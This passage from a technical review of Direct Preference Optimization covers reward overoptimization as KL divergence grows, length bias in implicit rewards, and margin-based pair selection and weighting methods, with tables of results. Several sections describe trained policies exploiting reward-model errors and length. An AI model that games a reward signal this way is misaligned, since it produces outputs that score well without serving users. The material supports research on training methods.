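Estimating reverse KL requires new samples, whereas the average chosen reward is already in the training log. Rafailov and colleagues estimated forward KL as the negative of the average log-ratio of the chosen responses. On held-out data, the win rate also rose and then fell as the square root of this estimate increased, both at the end of training and at intermediate checkpoints.

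A falling chosen reward can therefore accompany either better or worse responses, depending on how far it has fallen. As with margins, we have to divide the chosen reward by β before comparing runs. The estimate of forward KL still relies on the disputed assumption that the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference model.

### How much of the implicit reward is length

Since summed log-ratios can grow with length alone, Rafailov and colleagues measured how well length predicts the implicit reward. They sampled responses to held-out prompts from each policy and fitted

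$$h_\theta(x,y) = \gamma\,|y| + \text{error}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response and γ is the average log-ratio per unit of length. They reported $R^2$, the share of the variation in log-ratios that length explains. It was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and higher for policies with a small KL budget. Their hypothesis is that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move, relies on simple features such as length.

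Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimization. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, a length penalty changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but the win rate still rose and then fell. The penalty may even have made overoptimization worse. At low KL, the penalized model did worse than ordinary DPO. This fits Lamparth and colleagues' claim, which they extend to DPO, that correcting one bias in a reward redirects optimization towards others.

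### Larger models and online data

People labelled the original summary pairs, but GPT-4 judged the results, so part of the decline could reflect differences between human and GPT-4 judgments. A later experiment in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) removes that possibility by using one gold reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. It trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on Reddit summaries. At β = 0.01, the performance of DPO and most of its variants still peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined.

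IS-DPO gives each preference pair a weight that depends on how likely the current policy is to write the two responses, relative to the reference model. It caps the weights to keep a few pairs from dominating. Pairs the policy has moved away from count for less, so training slows down by itself at a KL of about 30 nats.

IS-DPO had the highest average win rate at both high and low β. Its KL divergence from the reference model was much lower than the other methods' at β = 0.01 but higher at β = 0.1.

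Barla and colleagues tested another remedy on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and report that it consistently improved on DPO, though this doesn't show that DPO's own win rate rose and fell. They train several policies on separate parts of the data and favour responses on which the policies agree. Roughly, the method uses the lowest probability that any policy gives each response. If three policies give response A probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25, and response B 0.70, 0.02 and 0.05, A becomes ten times as likely as B, although B has the slightly higher average.

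Online training, in which the policy learns from its own new responses, reduces overoptimization but does not eliminate it. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which both online and offline methods overoptimized, but online methods lost less quality and reached higher quality at a given KL divergence from the reference model.

Gao and colleagues use their formula to predict the benefit of collecting new labels in $k$ rounds. If the constants stay the same and the distances $d$ from each round add up, then

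$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k)$$

The peak moves $k$ times as far from the reference, and the gain there is $k$ times as large. With the constants from the middle row of the table, two rounds would move the peak from 20 nats to 80. They didn't test this prediction, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

### How the useful KL depends on the amount of data

More comparisons should let a policy move further before it starts to exploit errors. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculate how much further in a simplified model. The quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL budget of $K$ nats learns from $M$ comparisons and then picks a response. Its average gain is at most

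$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The budget limits the gain because a policy close to the reference can't be very selective. The data limit it because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $n$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise the bound.

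If every response is relevant to every prompt, so that $p = 1$, the useful budget is 7.6 nats with 1,000 comparisons and 12.2 nats with 100,000. A hundred times as much data raises the largest possible gain from 3.9σ to 4.9σ.

To test the relationship with $M$, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They used each trained model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to a prompt and recorded the highest gold score it achieved. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, a line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The gain clearly grows very slowly with data, but these fits are too close to distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. For the larger models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted best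 when the labels had no noise.

These experiments selected among existing responses and trained no policy, so they don't give DPO developers a KL limit in nats. Picking the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL of only 8 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than this kind of selection for the same gain, and DPO may do so too. Aouad and colleagues also increased their data by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, whereas many DPO datasets have one per prompt.

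### Why a threshold from one run fails in another

The summarization study covers one main task and models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the evidence for the rise and fall in win rate comes from the pattern across runs, not from comparing any two checkpoints.

Win rates also depend on the judge. On HH-RLHF, Nguyen and colleagues compared responses from DPO and from a length-penalized version of it with the dataset's chosen responses. A reward model gave the penalized version a higher win rate than DPO (83.9% against 81.8%), while GPT-4 gave DPO the higher win rate (71.1% against 58.0%). Even with a reliable judge, a win rate measures only preference, and a summary can win while containing a factual error.

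Suppose a developer finds that quality peaks at a KL of 20 nats and wants to stop the next run there. Several things can move the peak:

- The constants $a$ and $b$ can change with the model, the loss and the data, and a small change in their ratio moves the peak a long way.
- KL adds up over tokens. A total of 20 nats is 0.5 nats per token in a 40-token summary, but 0.05 in a 400-token answer.
- Some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting quality, as Gao and colleagues point out, and others change its behaviour greatly at little cost in KL. They therefore advise against using KL to compare different optimization methods.

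*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) illustrates the last point. It proposes a variant of DPO and compares it with ordinary DPO on HH-RLHF, using the same four values of β for both. The variant's best result was better than ordinary DPO's.

A margin threshold is also unreliable because the same margin corresponds to different log-ratio differences at different values of β, and because pairs from two easily distinguished sources produce large margins regardless of the quality of the policy's responses. It is safer to sample responses from several checkpoints of the current run and judge them directly. The KL at the best checkpoint is then a reasonable starting point for repeat runs with the same model, data, loss and β.

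## Using the margin to choose and weight training pairs

Developers can also use margins during training to decide which pairs to label, which labelled pairs to keep and how much weight to give each pair. These methods indirectly test whether the margin measures confidence, because the probabilities it implies, if accurate, should show where the model would learn from another label.

### Which pairs to send to annotators

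Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, select pairs on which the model is confident. In each round, the current policy writes two responses to each of a few thousand prompts, and the method picks the 128 pairs with the largest absolute margins. GPT-4 labels these pairs, and DPO training restarts from the original model on all the labels collected so far. They expect some of the confident predictions to be wrong, and confident errors have the largest gradient weights.

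They tested the rule on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model that wrote positive film reviews and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model that summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the reviews with the original model's reviews, and the summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the win rates, averaged over nine runs.

| Labels | Reviews, random pairs | Reviews, largest margins | Summaries, random pairs | Summaries, largest margins |
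|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 67% | 68% | 51% | 52% |
| 256 | 76% | 82% | 55% | 56% |
| 512 | 84% | 87% | 56% | 60% |

The rule can't help in the first round because the policy is still a copy of the reference, so every margin is zero. In later rounds, the rule selected many pairs that the model had ranked wrongly with high confidence. A calibrated model would make few such errors, so the method found useful pairs partly because the margins were unreliable.

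Gradient weights alone don't explain the gains. If a calibrated model implies a 95% preference for one response, 5% of the labels contradict it and have a weight of 0.95, while the rest have 0.05. The average is 0.095, compared with 0.50 for a pair with a margin of zero. The average rises to 0.41 if the model is right only 60% of the time, and exceeds 0.50 only if it is wrong more than half the time. Restarting from the original model also resets every weight to 0.50. Another possible explanation is that the responses in large-margin pairs differ more, which makes them easier for GPT-4 to judge and more informative to compare.

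Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, do the opposite. Their method, ADPO, requests a label only when the absolute margin is below 1.5, which corresponds to an implied preference below 82%. For other pairs, it treats the model's preferred response as the chosen one. (The printed formula has the inequality backwards, but the text and the label counts make the rule clear.) Margins start at zero, so ADPO requests every label at first and fewer as training continues.

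They trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on a dataset of about 62,000 pairs and averaged its scores on six benchmarks. The table also shows the scores on two of them: TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Training | Labels used | Six-benchmark average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.3 | 40.4 | 27.9 |
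| DPO | 62,000 | 58.7 | 41.9 | 29.7 |
| DPO, earlier checkpoint | 35,700 | 58.6 | 41.4 | 30.2 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.0 | 45.5 | 28.5 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.1 | 48.4 | 20.4 |

ADPO beat DPO with about half the labels, but ordinary DPO had made nearly all of its improvement after 35,700 labels. ADPO's advantage comes from TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks, it averages 61.7, slightly below DPO's 62.0. The model's own labels matter more than the choice of pairs. When Ji and colleagues dropped the confident pairs instead of letting the model label them, the average fell to about 58.5, below DPO's.

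Training the model on its own label for a pair pushes the pair's margin further in the same direction. If the model is confidently wrong about a pair, ADPO never collects the label that would correct it, and training reinforces the error. Muldrew and colleagues want to label these pairs. The GSM8K score at a threshold of 1.0 is well below the score before training, which may be a sign of this problem.

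### Uncertainty from gradients

A margin near zero doesn't necessarily mean that another label would help. If a thousand annotators have already split evenly on similar pairs, the ideal margin is zero and there is little left to learn. ADPO would still request labels for such pairs, because it can't distinguish an even split from a preference the model hasn't learned.

ActiveDPO, which Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *ACTIVEDPO*, estimates how well the existing labels determine a pair's margin. For each unlabelled pair, it computes the gradient of the difference between the two implicit rewards, $g$, which shows how changes to the model's parameters would change that difference. It then selects the pair with the highest value of

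$$\|g\|_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}$$

where $V$ adds up $gg^\top$ over the pairs already selected. Suppose the model has two parameters, and earlier pairs have given $V$ a value of 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second. A new pair whose gradient is (1, 0) scores 0.1, while one whose gradient is (0, 1) scores 1. The second pair is more valuable because the labels so far contain little information about that direction.

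For very wide, fully connected networks, Lin, Verma and colleagues prove that this score limits the error in the estimated reward difference. They argue that the result should extend to language models, but they don't fully prove it. To make the calculation practical, they take gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also scale the gradients to the same magnitude, because otherwise response length would affect the choice of pairs.

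Experiments with ActiveDPO used Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. In each round, 50 pairs were selected from 3,000. A reward model trained on human preferences both labeled the pairs and scored the final responses. ActiveDPO generally achieved higher average rewards than random selection and two other methods, although the differences tended to be smaller for larger models.

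The large-margin rule, one of those other methods, worked well on Gemma but did worse than random selection on Llama 2. Lin, Verma and colleagues suggest that large margins often reveal errors early in training, when the implicit reward is inaccurate, but that as the reward improves, the rule increasingly selects pairs the model already ranks correctly. If so, the rule works best when the margin is least reliable as a measure of confidence.

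### Which labelled pairs to keep

Even when the pairs are already labeled, developers can save computation by training on only some of them. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They compute the margins using a DPO-trained Llama 3 model and that model's reference, then train a different model on the selected pairs.

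The table gives length-controlled win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, which scored 2.6% before preference training. SDPO, a 2025 method by Chengqian Gao and colleagues, favours pairs that have large policy margins and fairly low reward-model uncertainty.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest margins, 10% | SDPO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% | 16.6% |
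| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% | 17.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 16.7% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.1% |

The small-margin pairs beat a random 10% on all four datasets, usually by about one point. On Skywork, a random 10% also beat the full dataset, so part of the apparent gain from selection there comes from training on less data. SDPO did no better than random selection in any of these comparisons, but it beat random selection on all four datasets when Qi and colleagues trained separate reward models. These SDPO results come from Qi and colleagues, who developed a competing method.

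Keeping only a tenth of the data can also remove examples that matter for a particular skill. A reward model trained on the selected Skywork pairs scored 75.9% on RewardBench, compared with 78.1% for one trained on every pair. The gap was larger on the benchmark's reasoning section, where the two models scored 61.4% and 83.5% respectively.

"Smallest" here means lowest, counting negative values, rather than closest to zero. If the selecting model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, every pair it keeps has a negative margin. The method may then select strong disagreements instead of pairs with margins near zero, which would make it more like the rule of Muldrew and colleagues than its name suggests. The theoretical argument for the method covers only margins of zero or more.

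Some of those disagreements will be labelling errors. Suppose 95% of careful annotators prefer A, but 10% of all labels flip at random. B then wins 14% of the recorded comparisons, made up of 4.5 percentage points of real preferences for B and 9.5 of errors. A good model would prefer A, so about two thirds of the labels that contradict it would be wrong.

The results on SHP fit this concern. A reward model trained on the 5% of pairs with the lowest margins scored 62.8% on RewardBench, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 70.1% for the full dataset. Too little data probably doesn't explain the lower score, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs and the Skywork selection succeeded with only about 7,700. Wrong labels may be concentrated among the pairs with the most negative margins, although Qi and colleagues didn't check the labels.

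### Why the selection rules seem to conflict

The methods disagree less than their descriptions suggest, because they use different models' margins at different times.

| Method | Whose margin | Are the pairs labelled? | Which pairs it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | The policy in training | No | Largest absolute margins |
| ADPO | The policy in training | No | Absolute margins below 1.5 |
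| Qi and colleagues | Another DPO model | Yes | Lowest margins, including negative ones |

Before anyone labels a pair, neither response is the chosen one, so only the absolute margin is meaningful. A large absolute margin could be a confident success or a confident error. Once the pair is labeled, the margin is positive for a success and negative for an error, so selecting low margins keeps the confident errors and drops the confident successes. Selecting large absolute margins before labeling and low signed margins after labeling can therefore pick out some of the same pairs, namely the confident errors.

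What a small margin means also depends on where the margin comes from. Early in training, most of a policy's margins are small because the policy has barely moved from the reference model. In a mature DPO model, a small margin may indicate a difficult distinction, a tie or a wrong label. The policy should train more on difficult distinctions and not at all on wrong labels. Training on real ties can also do harm. In the refusal experiment, pairs of near-identical refusals made models refuse less often. An external reward model's margins aren't small just because the policy is untrained, but a small one can still have any of the other three causes.

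### Adjusting β to the margin

Weighting methods keep the pairs but change how strongly each one affects the policy. β-DPO, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, sets a new β for each batch. As Rho (2025) explains in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, the formula is

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta\,\big[1 + a(\bar h - h_0)\big]$$

where $\bar h$ is the average log-ratio difference in the batch, $h_0$ is a threshold and $a$ controls the strength of the adjustment. Easy batches get a higher β, which makes the policy more conservative, and hard batches get a lower one. β-DPO also samples pairs within each batch, favouring those whose difference is close to the threshold. This reduces the influence of both very easy pairs and pairs that may have wrong labels.

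Suppose the base β is 0.1, $a$ is 0.5 and the threshold is 4 nats. A batch with an average difference of 6 nats gets a β of 0.2, and one with an average of 3 gets 0.05. At an average of 1, β would be −0.05, which would train the policy to prefer the rejected responses. Rho points out this instability and notes that every pair in a mixed batch gets the same β.

A changing β also makes the margin harder to read as a probability. If a pair appears in batches with different β values, no single β converts its final log-ratio difference into the preference probability that the model was trained to fit.

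### Weights that distort the preference on purpose

Rho's alternative, MADPO, trains a separate reward model first and uses its margin, $\Delta$, to weight each pair's DPO loss:

$$w(\Delta) = \begin{cases} \sigma(c\,\Delta)\,/\,\sigma(\Delta) & \text{if } \Delta > -\tau \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The multiplier $c$ is greater than 1 when the absolute margin $|\Delta|$ is below the threshold $\tau$, and less than 1 above it. The second line prevents a pair from receiving a very large weight when the reward model's prediction is confident but contradicts the label.

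Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A, the reward model estimates this correctly, and $c$ is 3. Each label for A then has a weight of 1.29 and each label for B a weight of 0.57. These weights turn a split of 6 to 4 into 7.7 to 2.3, which raises the margin that minimizes the loss from 0.41 to 1.22 and the implied preference from 60% to 77%. MADPO makes the policy overstate the preference so that it learns more from subtle differences.

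Rho proves that the best margin is $c\Delta$, which is meant to weaken strong preferences as well as amplify weak ones, but this can't hold above the threshold, where the second line of the formula applies. If $\Delta$ is 8, $\tau$ is 7 and $c$ is 0.5, the intended margin is 4, but the rare labels for the other response keep their full weight, and the best margin is 7.98. With a single label, the best margin is still infinite, because multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum.

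Rho trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Reddit summaries and had a language model judge the results. MADPO's net win rate, its share of wins minus its share of losses, was 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO and 2 to 11 points against β-DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. Most of the gain came from amplifying small margins. Against the original model, a version that only amplified small margins had a net win rate of 80 to 83 points, a version that only weakened large ones had 48 to 52, and DPO had 42 to 45.

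### Targets based on the rest of the batch

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, instead give each pair a margin to aim for. Their method builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens. The quantity it compares is therefore different from the reward margin:

$$r = \beta\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right]$$

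AMaPO computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of $r$ in the batch, then sets

$$\gamma = \max\!\left(\frac{\mu-r}{s}\,\mu,\; 0\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r-t)$$

where the target $t$ is $\beta e^{\gamma}$ if γ is positive and zero otherwise. The table uses β = 3, close to the value that worked best in their tests, with a batch mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Pair's value of $r$ | Target $t$ | Gradient weight without a target | Gradient weight with the target |
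|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8.2 | 0.73 | 0.9999 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Pairs just below and just above the batch average are therefore treated very differently, even if annotators agree about them equally often. The formula also works as intended only when the average is positive. If it is negative, pairs above it get positive targets and pairs below it get none, which is the opposite of the intended result.

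On the Llama 3 8B base model, AMaPO's length-controlled win rate was 26.4%, compared with 18.2% for DPO and 22.0% for SimPO, so SimPO alone achieved almost half of the improvement over DPO. The evidence for the adaptive target is mixed. Removing any one of four components lowered the base model's score, but on the instruction-tuned version, removing any one of three of them raised the score from 46.1% to between 47.1% and 48.6%.

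Deng and colleagues also measured ranking accuracy on RM-Bench, which includes pairs whose better response has the worse style. On those pairs, the Llama 3 base model scored 15.0% when trained with DPO and 25.4% when trained with AMaPO. Both scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so both trained models still usually ranked the response with the better style higher.

### A noise scale for each prompt

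None of these weighting rules separates a small difference in quality from a noisy judgment. One could divide each margin by a noise scale for its prompt, $q(x)$, before applying the logistic function. Estimating that scale from held-out pairs would be better, because margins on training pairs can grow through memorization, whether or not annotators would agree.

The noise scale $q$ affects both the size of the first update and the margin needed to reach a given preference probability. On a prompt with $q$ = 4, the first update is a quarter as large as on a prompt with $q$ = 1, because the slope of the loss is divided by 4. But a 75% preference then requires an unscaled margin of 4.4 instead of 1.10. At an unscaled margin of 8, the gradient on the $q$ = 4 prompt is about 90 times the gradient on the $q$ = 1 prompt. Dividing by a noise scale therefore doesn't simply make the policy more cautious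 on noisy prompts.

The margins would also need normalizing for length. Otherwise, a prompt with long responses could appear to need a different noise scale only because log-ratios add up over tokens.

Even then, the fitted scale may not reflect annotator noise. A model may produce erratic margins on an unfamiliar topic even if every annotator would make the same choice. Checking the interpretation would require several annotations per prompt, to see whether annotators disagree more where the fitted scale is larger.

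### Why better scores don't establish calibration

A selection rule can work well with badly calibrated margins. Doubling every margin would not change which pairs have the 128 largest absolute margins or which fall in the lowest 10%, so the rules of Muldrew and colleagues and of Qi and colleagues depend only on the order of the margins. ADPO uses a numerical threshold, but Ji and colleagues compared several values by benchmark score. If every margin were twice as large, a threshold of 3 would select the same pairs as 1.5 does now.

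The weighting results are even less informative about calibration, because some methods improve responses by moving the margin away from the preference log-odds. MADPO does this by design, and AMaPO changes the targets depending on which other pairs are in the batch. Using a separate noise scale for each prompt could more plausibly improve the preference probabilities, but a higher win rate wouldn't show that it had, because win rate measures the quality of the policy's responses, not the accuracy of those probabilities.

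Testing calibration directly requires labels for a random sample of pairs, including those the selection rule would skip. ADPO labels roughly 30,000 pairs itself, and the labels it requests for other pairs can't be used to find errors among these. Having annotators label a random 300 of the 30,000 would cost about 1% as much as having them label all of them. If the model's choice were wrong on 15% of the sample, the estimated error rate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether confidence above 82% is justified on average.
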